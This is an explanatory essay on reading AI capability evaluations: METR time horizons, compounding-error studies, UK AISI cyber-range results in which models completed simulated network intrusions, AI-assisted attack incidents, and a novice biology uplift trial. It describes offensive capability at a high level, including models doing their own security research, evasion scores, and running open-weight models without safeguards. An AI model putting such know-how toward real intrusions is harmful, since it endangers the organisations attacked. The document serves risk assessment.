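Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure in every hour, and the other half a 60% risk. On average, agents have a 35% risk of failing in the first hour. If they are still on track after three hours, they are probably working on the easier kind, and their risk in the fourth hour is 14%. The average hazard rate falls by more than half, even though the rate for each kind of task is constant. The same could happen with people, since METR's human data combine testers of different ability.

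There is good evidence that tasks of the same length differ this much. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on every task, six attempts at each would give mixed results on 97% of the tasks. Even if its chances were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would succeed on all six attempts at only one task in seven. So its 50% average came mostly from combining tasks it could nearly always do with tasks it could almost never do.

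GPT-5 had mixed results on only a third of the tasks near the horizon, which suggests that an individual task goes from failure to success fairly quickly. If the success rate on each task rose slowly over many doublings of the horizon, GPT-5 would have had mixed results on most of these tasks.

A rough calculation converts that third into a length of time. Suppose the difficulty of tasks of the same length follows a bell curve, whose middle third is about a third as wide as its middle 80%. If the average success rate takes 7.4 doublings to rise from 10% to 90%, the success rate on a single task would take about 2.5. At four months per doubling, that is 10 months for a single task and 30 months for the average. The estimate of 2.5 doublings rests on one model and one range of task lengths, so it could easily be wrong by a doubling or more. It is below the simple model's 4.4, which is plausible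 if real tasks leave room for a few mistakes, because such room also shortened the rise in the simple model.

METR's comparison of two successive Anthropic models gives more direct evidence. It looked at the six public tasks on which Opus 4.5 did not already have a perfect score:

| What the task's name refers to | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| Symbolic regression | 0% | 83% |
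| Code contests in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| A small scaling law | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing an embedding | 50% | 100% |
| Judging which option does worse | 0% | 0% |

Success rates on three of these tasks started at zero. Two rose to nearly 100% in a single release, while the third stayed at zero. METR selected these tasks because Opus 4.6 did unusually well on them, so they show that such jumps can happen but exaggerate how often they do. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

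METR's data therefore support both views of the curve. Average success on a large class of tasks, such as all software jobs that take a week, rises over years, and a forecaster can follow it. But on a particular task, the whole rise can happen between one model and the next. The average is a poor guide to when that will happen, because some tasks of the same length change several doublings before others. Somebody worried about a specific dangerous task needs to know where it lies in that range, and how long the task takes a person is only a rough indication.

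### When one mistake leads to another

METR's results can't show what happens inside a long task, so researchers have built artificial tasks in which they can check every step. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

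All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of still being free of mistakes within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy on each turn would not have fallen that low until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, even though the researchers scored each turn only on whether the model had updated its previous total correctly.

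They considered whether the conversation had become too long for the model to handle well or the model was reacting to its own mistakes. To separate these explanations, they rewrote the conversation history, inserted wrong answers at a chosen rate, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, and larger models mostly overcame that loss. But the more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the worse every model did, including models with more than 200 billion parameters. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. Language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, so when the text is full of errors, they tend to produce more errors.

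Self-conditioning can't explain the first mistake in a run, because the model has no earlier mistakes of its own to imitate. It therefore doesn't affect a score that requires every step to be right. It matters for tasks in which an agent could still recover, because it makes the agent less reliable when it has a mistake to fix.

Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this problem. The accuracy of Qwen3's thinking versions at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning rewards such models for being right instead of for continuing the text, and because they work through each turn without looking back at their earlier answers. Removing old turns from the conversation helped ordinary models too, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

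Reasoning also let models do many more additions in one answer. The researchers looked for the longest sum that each model got right at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six numbers. Its thinking version, R1, could add more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 2,176. Under the simple model, a system that adds six numbers correctly 80% of the time would add a hundred correctly only about 2% of the time. R1 did so at least 80% of the time, so one change in method achieved a gain that would otherwise have required halving the error rate at least four times.

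Adding numbers is much easier to check than real work, and a model can add them in any order, so the steps in a long sum depend on each other less than they seem to. All these models are old by now. The researchers also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, but they describe it as a property of current models that training could change.

Better performance on single steps may also do little for long tasks. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) linked school maths problems into chains in which each answer supplied a number for the next problem. Their main model, a version of Qwen-2.5 with 3 billion parameters, solved 83% of single problems. If errors were independent, it should have solved 69% of two-problem chains and 57% of three-problem chains, but it solved 35% and 20%.

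They then trained copies of the model in different ways, using the same amount of computation for each. One copy trained only on single problems, and another started with single problems and moved on to chains of up to five.

| Training | One problem | Two in a chain | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
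| Chains of increasing length | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

Training on single problems raised the single-problem score by four points and left the score on longer chains almost unchanged. The copy trained on chains was slightly worse at single problems but solved two and a half times as many five-problem chains. A tester who gave both copies only single problems would have wrongly concluded that the copy trained on single problems was better at long tasks.

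Motwani and colleagues explain the gap with a second kind of reliability. At each step a model has to solve the problem and also keep track of earlier results, and the chance of doing the second falls as the chain gets longer. In their formula, the chance of being right up to step j is

s(j) = p × σ(j) × s(j − 1),

where p is the chance of solving a single problem and σ(j) is the chance of carrying the earlier results through correctly. The simple model assumes that σ is always 1.

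Part of the gap may arise because inserting one answer into the next problem can give it awkward numbers, making the later problems harder than the originals. The model was also very small, and today's agents carry results forward much better. But the experiment separates two quantities that p^n combines, skill at individual steps and skill at connecting them, and a developer can improve one without the other. Partial-credit scores may therefore fail to give early warning. If training improves only the connecting skill, agents will complete more tasks while their scores on individual steps stay level.

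### The dispute over high reliability

A 50% success rate is enough to compare models but too low for most work. Gary Marcus made this objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* when METR published its result for Mythos Preview in May 2026. He argued that the model had reached the limit of METR's tasks only by the standard of 50% success, that it was still well short of that limit at 80%, and that nobody had data at 95% or 99%.

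Besides the shortage of suitable tasks, METR worries that small faults in its tests would have large effects on a 99% horizon. If the marking program wrongly rejected correct work on one task in a hundred, a perfect agent would score 99%. METR does expect the 99% horizon to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at nearly the same rate. In its original 2025 study, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days.

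A known growth rate is of limited use without a starting point, and estimates of the starting point differ widely. Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's curve does. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a k of 0.6, the Weibull figure is about 37 seconds, and a figure twenty times as long would be about 12 minutes. A factor of twenty is 4.3 doublings, so at four months per doubling, two forecasters who disagreed only about the curve would differ by 17 months on when agents will do a given task with 99% reliability. At seven months per doubling, they would differ by 30 months.

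The existing data can't settle which curve is right. Hamilton found that METR's curve fits slightly better, while Ord considers the Weibull slightly more plausible before looking at the data. METR tested several curves by hiding whole families of tasks and predicting the results on them. The Weibull and METR's usual curve did about equally well, and a version of METR's curve with the same slope for every model did best.

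The curves also differ for tasks far beyond the 50% horizon. These tasks matter more for misuse, because an attacker who can retry may need only one success in ten. METR's curve for Opus 4.6 implies a 10% chance of completing a task of nearly 500 hours. A Weibull curve with a k of 0.6 and the same 50% horizon falls to 10% at about 89 hours. METR had no task longer than 30 hours, so it could not check either figure.

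In a Princeton study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined a different aspect of reliability, whether an agent behaves the same way each time. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks, which involve web browsing and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made some of the agents' tools fail, and asked the agents how confident they were. They combined the results into a reliability score, which improved only slightly over the period while accuracy rose a great deal. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the general-assistant tasks.

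This doesn't mean that the 99% horizon is growing more slowly than the 50% horizon, because the score deliberately leaves accuracy out. The researchers measure the consistency of outcomes on a task as

(2q − 1)²,

where q is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always fails gets a perfect 1, one that succeeds half the time gets 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time gets 0.64. An agent that improves from never completing a task to completing it 90% of the time therefore becomes less consistent, though it has become far more useful, and possibly more dangerous. Some loss of consistency is what one would expect while tasks are changing from failure to success.

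The Princeton results still count against assuming that every task changes quickly. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents which could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, even with deliberate randomness turned off where the model allowed it. GPT-5 was more consistent on METR's tasks, where two-thirds of the outcomes were all success or all failure. The Princeton study covers only two sets of tasks, with one way of running the agents on each, so the difference may lie in the tasks. Customer service conversations can go differently every time, unlike a programming problem, which stays the same.

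Many of the models were also sensitive to wording. They coped well when a tool stopped working, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the same request. The newest models handled rewording modestly better. A model that fails a dangerous task on every attempt in a safety test may therefore be failing only because of how the tester worded the request, and repeating the test in the same words would not reveal this.

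## Cyberattacks: what partial scores, completed attacks and incident counts each show

Most capability tests measure either how far an AI system got or whether it finished. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports both for some of its cyber ranges, so the two scores can be compared on the same attempts. Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks that an AI agent can attack without harming anyone.

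### Steps and completions on The Last Ones

The range with the longest record is The Last Ones, which imitates a small company's network. It has about 20 machines in four separate parts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The attack has 32 steps, starting with exploring the network and ending at a protected database. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps fall into nine milestones, and that testers score an agent's progress by the milestones it reaches.

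AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports the results of ten attempts by each of the leading models. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and finished three times, making it the first model to finish. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested later, finished six times out of ten.

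Opus 4.6 completed half of the attack's steps on average and never finished it, while Mythos Preview averaged a little over two-thirds of the steps and sometimes finished. AISI's chart of steps covers several generations of models, going back to GPT-4o, but a chart of completed attacks would have been empty until Mythos Preview. On this range, partial scores gave a warning before any model could complete the attack, which pass-or-fail scores could not do.

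Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps combines two very different kinds of attempt. Its three completed runs account for 96 steps. All ten runs add up to about 220, so the seven that failed must have averaged about 18, not much more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. About four-fifths of the rise from 16 to 22 came from the three completed runs, so the rise doesn't mean that every attempt got six steps further.

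### What an average of 16 or 22 steps implies

If the simple model from the earlier sections were right, the average number of steps would be enough to predict how often an agent finishes. The calculation here is this reference's own, not AISI's. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard, that the agent gets each one right with probability p, and that the first failure ends the run. The chance of completing at least one step is p, the chance of completing at least two is p², and so on, so

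average steps = p + p² + … + p³² = p × (1 − p³²) / (1 − p).

The chance of finishing is p³². Solving the first equation for p and putting the answer into the second gives:

| Model | Average steps | Implied chance per step | Implied chance of finishing | Actual completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 22 | 97.6% | 46% | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 97.6% | 46% | 3 of 10 |

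(The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from The Decoder. AISI's later post gives 3 of 10.)

All three AI models finished less often than the simple model predicts, but ten attempts are too few to conclude much. An AI model with a 22% chance of finishing would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time. One with a 46% chance would finish three or fewer of ten attempts about 25% of the time. The average step counts are uncertain too. With only ten runs, the first version of Mythos Preview could easily have a true average of 19 steps. Its predicted chance of finishing would then be 33%, close to the rate AISI saw.

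The same caution applies to the newer version's increase from three completions to six. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would give the newer one at least six of the nine completions about 18% of the time. The newer version also did better on a second range, which gives AISI stronger evidence that it had improved.

Unequal steps are a bigger problem for the calculation than small samples. An agent that always completes the first 16 of 32 steps and always fails the 17th averages 16 steps but never finishes. An agent that fails the first step half the time and otherwise completes all 32 also averages 16 steps, but it finishes half its attempts. An average of 16 is therefore compatible with any completion rate from 0% to 50%, and an average of 22 with any rate from 0% to 69%. To narrow these ranges, a tester needs to know where the runs stopped. If ten runs all stopped at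 the same step, that would suggest the agent lacks one skill, which the next model might have.

An agent on The Last Ones can retry a failed step until its budget runs out, so the assumption that the first failure ends the run is also wrong. The agent also faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. Unsuccessful runs usually end when the agent uses up its budget, which AISI set at 100 million tokens. AISI found that models were still making progress at that limit, and expected Mythos Preview to do better with more tokens.

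So Opus 4.6's zero means only that it didn't finish within 100 million tokens, and it might finish with more. The score depends on the budget as well as the agent's ability. If an agent needed 4.5 million tokens for every step, it would run out during the 23rd step every time, but with a budget of 144 million it would always finish all 32. AISI has to set some limit, but an attacker with more money can set a higher one. For that attacker, the number of steps per million tokens may be more informative than the number of completions.

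### A zero that said little about the skill in question

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, covers operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it. A reader who saw only that result might have concluded that AI systems could not yet attack industrial equipment.

AISI warned against this conclusion because Mythos Preview had got stuck in the parts of the range that simulate ordinary office computing, so the test gave almost no evidence of how it would have handled the industrial part. The newer version then completed Cooling Tower in three of its ten attempts. AISI notes that its estimates can change meaningfully with later versions of the same model, even without a new release. This is a problem for any safety policy that schedules tests around releases.

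AISI also runs isolated exercises, in which a model has to find and exploit a single weakness instead of linking dozens of steps. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 52% of attempts at the expert level and GPT-5.5 on 71%. GPT-5.4 had never finished The Last Ones in ten tries. A model can therefore succeed on about half its attempts at hard individual exercises and still never finish a long attack, then start finishing it after what looks like a moderate gain. Multiplying per-step chances predicts roughly this pattern, although the exercises are not the steps of the range, so their success rates don't belong in the formula.

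### Zero Energy

Those results came from networks with planted weaknesses and a route the designers laid out. AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The range has stronger security controls and no planted way in. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, helped review its design. The work took five months. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

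On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut its twelfth short.

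A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time, so twelve successes out of twelve do not mean that the model will always succeed. Similarly, if GPT-5.6 Sol's failures also came from 12 attempts, a true success rate of 22% would have produced them about 5% of the time. Even on these cautious figures, the success rate rose from at most around one in five to more than three in four in one generation. This was a large step, since in the simple model a rise from 22% to 76% takes about two and a half halvings of the error rate.

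It was also a much sharper change than the one on The Last Ones, where completions rose from none to three to six out of ten over successive versions. Both are pass-or-fail scores on long attacks. Such scores sometimes move through intermediate values instead of jumping from one extreme to the other between two models.

One possible reason for the sharper change is that the older model lacked an ability that every run needed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports that the two Astra models did their own security research, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments, and built or repaired the tools they needed. If Zero Energy can't be solved without such research and GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't do it, that model would have scored zero even if it could do everything else. This guess fits the facts, but to test it AISI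 would need to compare where the older model's runs stopped with what the newer models did at the same point.

Zero Energy also shows why partial credit gets harder to give as tests become more realistic. On The Last Ones, testers can count steps because they designed the route. Nobody designed a route through Zero Energy, so testers had no list of steps to count before the first success. They could still note which parts of the network a model had reached, but they couldn't know how much work remained. This closely fits Barak's objection that people may be unable to break a hard task into parts until someone has solved it.

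The pass-or-fail score also stops being useful once a model succeeds every time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both scored 100%, but they were not equally dangerous. Help Net Security reports that the median successful attack took 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. (The five hours in many headlines was the fastest run, which cost about $50.) For a criminal who wants to attack many companies, the 60% fall in median cost may matter as much as the last few percentage points of reliability.

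### One target and a whole suite

A company called Irregular, which tests AI models on offensive security, compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on much broader sets of tasks. The results in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* look far less dramatic than those from Zero Energy:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-stage attack scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Challenges on real software and devices, all levels | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
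| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | none | none |

These are the same two models, and Irregular also counts only finished results. For instance, the challenges in the lower rows require the model to reach a defined objective on real, current products with no planted flaw. The difference is the number of targets. A score for one target can go straight from 0% to 100%, but unless models start succeeding on all the targets at once, a score for 226 rises gradually, like the share of the thousand hurdles that Barak's athlete clears.

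Suppose one model can break into the weakest 27 of 100 company networks, and its successor can break into the weakest 59. The average success rate looks like steady progress, but the risk to the 40th-weakest company has gone from zero to certainty, while the risk to the 80th has not changed yet. Zero Energy would be one of the 32 networks that only the newer model can enter.

GPT-6 Astra's results on Irregular's ten scenarios were more mixed. It succeeded at least once on nine of them and averaged 59% over all ten. Its average on those nine was therefore about 66%, so on several of them it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. This is normal for a model whose success rates are still rising on many tasks, and it makes the clean sweep on Zero Energy look more like one end of a range than the typical result.

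Irregular sorts the challenges by how difficult it predicts they will be. For GPT-5.6 Sol, those predictions were of no use below the Elite level, and the model did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones. A defender would have been wrong to assume that it would master the easy targets before starting on the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra did best on the Easy challenges by a wide margin, as one would expect.

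No model solved an Elite challenge. As on The Last Ones before April, the pass-or-fail score doesn't show how close a model is to success. Both models could be far from it, or GPT-6 Astra could be one skill short. Irregular says that the abilities it saw did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. That describes the present well enough, but it doesn't indicate how long this will remain true.

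The average also doesn't show how little one skill changed. On Irregular's smaller exercises, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% in evasion (avoiding detection), compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 100% in the other two areas.

### What the ranges leave out

That flat result for evasion matters because a real attack on a well-run company has to get past people who are watching, and the ranges barely test this. Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines but had no security staff and no AI system responding to alarms. If evasion stays at about an even chance, it will limit a model's success against a well-run company, and further gains on undefended ranges will be a poor guide to that success. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as saying the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

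AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which is the right way to find out what a model can do. The results don't show what a member of the public could do with it. That person would also have to get round the safeguards and the developer's monitoring, unless they obtained the model without either.

A misconfigured router also helped the models. AISI had intended them to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but the router let them reach protected internal systems directly. They still had no login details, but a real attacker would have to gain this access first. The test therefore shows that the models could take over a hardened network from a foothold inside it, but not whether they could have gained that foothold themselves. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately. The mistake made the test easier than intended, but it did not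 make the comparison between the models unfair if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage.

Help Net Security lists several smaller ways the test was unrealistic. AISI had to turn off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons, the software lacked the latest security updates, and the network was small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.

Other features of the test made the models look weaker than they might be in use. The models had no internet access and no human to help when they got stuck, and AISI did not measure how much they could help a human attacker. The Jakarta Post reports AISI's view that the findings are "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI also thought the findings supported the conclusion that both models had reached the "Critical" level in OpenAI's own safety framework, according to Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber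 test in just 5 hours* (2026).

It is hard to say which set of caveats matters more, and it probably varies by company. Haigh thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. He considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without help. This claim concerns weaker targets, which may have nobody watching for intruders, so it is compatible with his warning that the results do not prove AI can reliably defeat any hardened organisation.

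### Attacks outside the tests

If better models were already making attacks more common, records of real incidents should show an increase. The NCSC has reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September 2026. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the agency saw attackers connecting AI models to ordinary security tools, so that the models could plan, look at the results and try again. Organisations in several sectors reported such attempts, and some had systems compromised or services interrupted.

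According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited known weaknesses, and the tools gave them no abilities that an ordinary attacker lacked. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. This differs from what the Astra models did on Zero Energy, and it is much closer to the graded view of risk than to the all-or-nothing one. In the formula that multiplies attempts, chance of success and harm per success, cheap automation mainly raises the number of attempts. A cyber range measures only the chance of success against a target chosen for its difficulty. Attacks on easy targets could therefore increase while every model's score on the hardest range stayed at zero.

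The size of the rise is unclear because it is described only as "marked". AI-assisted attacks can also rise without any increase in the total number of attacks. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks a month and use AI in 50 of them, and a few months later they still carry out 1,000 but use AI in 500. AI-assisted attacks have risen tenfold, but the public is no worse off unless the new ones succeed more often or do more damage. Investigators have also become more likely to look for signs of AI, so they will find more of it even if criminals use it no more than before.

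Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or under 7 a day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

An increase of that size is unlikely to be chance, but it could have causes other than better AI:

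- One break-in at a company that stores data for hundreds of others can lead to hundreds of reports. The regulator's total would then count customers and not attacks.
- A newly discovered flaw in a widely used program can expose thousands of organisations in the same fortnight, and criminals can exploit it with or without AI.
- Companies report breaches when they find them, which may be months after they happen. News about AI attacks could have led many to search their systems and to report what they might once have kept quiet.

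Sixteen days is also a short period to compare with a spring average, especially if somebody picked those days because the number was high. Researchers could better distinguish these explanations by counting separate intrusions, recording when each began and checking how many show direct evidence of AI use. If AI has made attacks permanently cheaper, the daily figure should stay high for months, whereas a rise caused by a single supplier or flaw should fall back once the affected companies have reported.

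Better access to AI models could also explain the rise, even without a new advance at the frontier. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's safeguards. AISI found that such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones in cyber ability in 2025, and that the gap had since narrowed. Haigh estimates the gap at 4 to 6 months. If so, models comparable to the first version of Mythos Preview would have become freely available between August and October 2026, about when the NCSC noticed the rise. The timing fits this explanation, but AISI warned that its measurements could not show whether open models would match Mythos Preview's jump in ability. Using the same estimate, Haigh expects open models comparable to the Astra models during 2027.

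Individual cases do not settle the matter either. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions, suffered an attack in late November 2026 that left some services offline for a week. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham called it "AI-enabled". The government is still investigating and has not said who was responsible or which tools they used, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether AI did something the attackers could not have done themselves or only saved them time.

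Incident records also leave out attacks that nobody notices, and more careful counting would not fix this. Victims of ransomware know they have been attacked because the criminals demand payment, and users notice when a website fails. But a spy who copies a company's research and leaves quietly may never appear in the figures. The company in Zero Energy had commercial research worth stealing.

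## Laboratory biology: what a pass-or-fail endpoint showed and what it missed

Testing whether AI helps people do laboratory work takes months and many volunteers, whereas a tester can rerun a cyber range overnight. The largest public test of this kind is a randomised trial that Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) mainly measured whether participants finished the work, but they also recorded how far each person got.

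### The trial and its main result

The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The AI group could use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

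The trial had five tasks, all using low-risk materials. Three of them (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) formed a core sequence that models making a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three as the primary outcome, so they could not pick a more flattering measure afterwards. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that they chose this outcome because someone who fails any one of the three cannot construct a virus.

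| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the measure the researchers had chosen as decisive. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the result, and most expected something quite different. Their median forecasts were 27% with AI and 12% without. The virologists overestimated both groups the most.

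### Why nine completions say so little

The risk ratio, which is the AI group's completion rate divided by the other group's, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Statisticians call this a floor effect. When a test is so hard that nearly everyone fails, a difference between the groups has little room to show. The precision of the ratio depends mainly on how many people succeeded, and only nine did. With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 to reach the usual standard of statistical significance on the trial's one-sided test. Twelve would have fallen short, even though the AI group's success rate would then have been well over twice the internet group's.

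The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that gap. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the 6.6% rate they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion (to a rate of about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%).

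When few people succeed without AI, a trial needs many more participants to detect the same relative improvement. Suppose AI makes success 1.4 times as likely. If 55% of people succeed without it, as in cell culture, a trial needs just over 50 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If 6.6% succeed without it, the trial needs about 1,300 per group.

The null result rules out a very large effect. If the AI group's true completion rate had been the 27% that forecasters expected, the chance of seeing four or fewer completions would have been about one in a million. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable a quarter of novices to do this work in eight weeks, but its result is consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

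### How AI could lead on most tasks and trail on the sequence

Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so finishing the sequence meant succeeding at both cloning and virus production. In the AI group, 14 people managed virus production, and 4 of them also managed cloning. In the internet group, the figures were 9 and 5. If success at the two tasks were independent, about two people in each group would have done both. The same capable or persistent people evidently tended to succeed at more than one task, so multiplying the average success rates underestimates how many people finish. The numbers are also so small that one more finisher in the AI group and one fewer in the internet group would have put the AI group ahead.

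To use data from the other tasks too, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five, allowing for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. (The upper limit matches the one for the primary outcome by coincidence.) This measure is more sensitive than counting completions, but the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished, and it depends on the assumption that AI's effect on one task is evidence about its effect on the others.

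Cell culture provides the clearest single result. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded, against 62.5% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). Among all randomised participants, the difference narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059). Excluding people who drop out can bias a comparison, though here the groups lost almost equal numbers. The researchers also tested four tasks as secondary outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect on any of them, there would still be roughly a one in five chance that at least one would produce a P value of 0.059 or lower.

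The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. The AI group was ahead on 21 of them and behind only on the final step of cloning. The results for steps within a task are linked, because anyone who reaches the fifth step has also passed the first four. A few more people getting started can therefore put a group ahead at every step. Under the researchers' model of progress, which accounts for this, the probability that AI helped is between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

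Partial scores also depend on where researchers set the threshold. For virus production, ten people in each group reached the registered milestone (an intermediate result), while 14 people in one group and 9 in the other met the pass mark for the whole task. The researchers had lowered that pass mark to a fifth of its original level after the trial, because the materials they had supplied made the original too demanding. They did this before they knew who was in which group, so they could not have been trying to favour either one.

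### A step that people had not really passed

In the cloning task, participants first used a computer to work out which materials they needed, and then did the laboratory work. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials, and the trial recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones, but only 12 finished the task. It therefore looked as though the models had helped with the thinking and the novices had lacked hands-on skill.

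*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, checked this against the participants' notebooks. Many of the 56 had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials and another 4 used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did. The success rate for the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original records.

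Bad advice from the models was partly to blame. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice would struggle to notice these errors. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better.

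If all 60 people had used the right materials and method and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have finished cloning instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Better advice on cloning would also have improved the primary outcome less than it improved cloning. Only 14 people in the AI group managed virus production, so this advice alone could not have raised completions above 14 of 77 (18%) unless the time it saved had helped people with the other tasks. Still, 14 completions would have been enough to turn the null result into a significant one.

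This is a problem for relying on partial credit, because the step-level record was the more detailed measure but was misleading about where the obstacle was.

### Two readings of the same result

On one reading, the null result is the one that matters, because unfinished work does no harm. Forecasters gave this reading some weight. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it.

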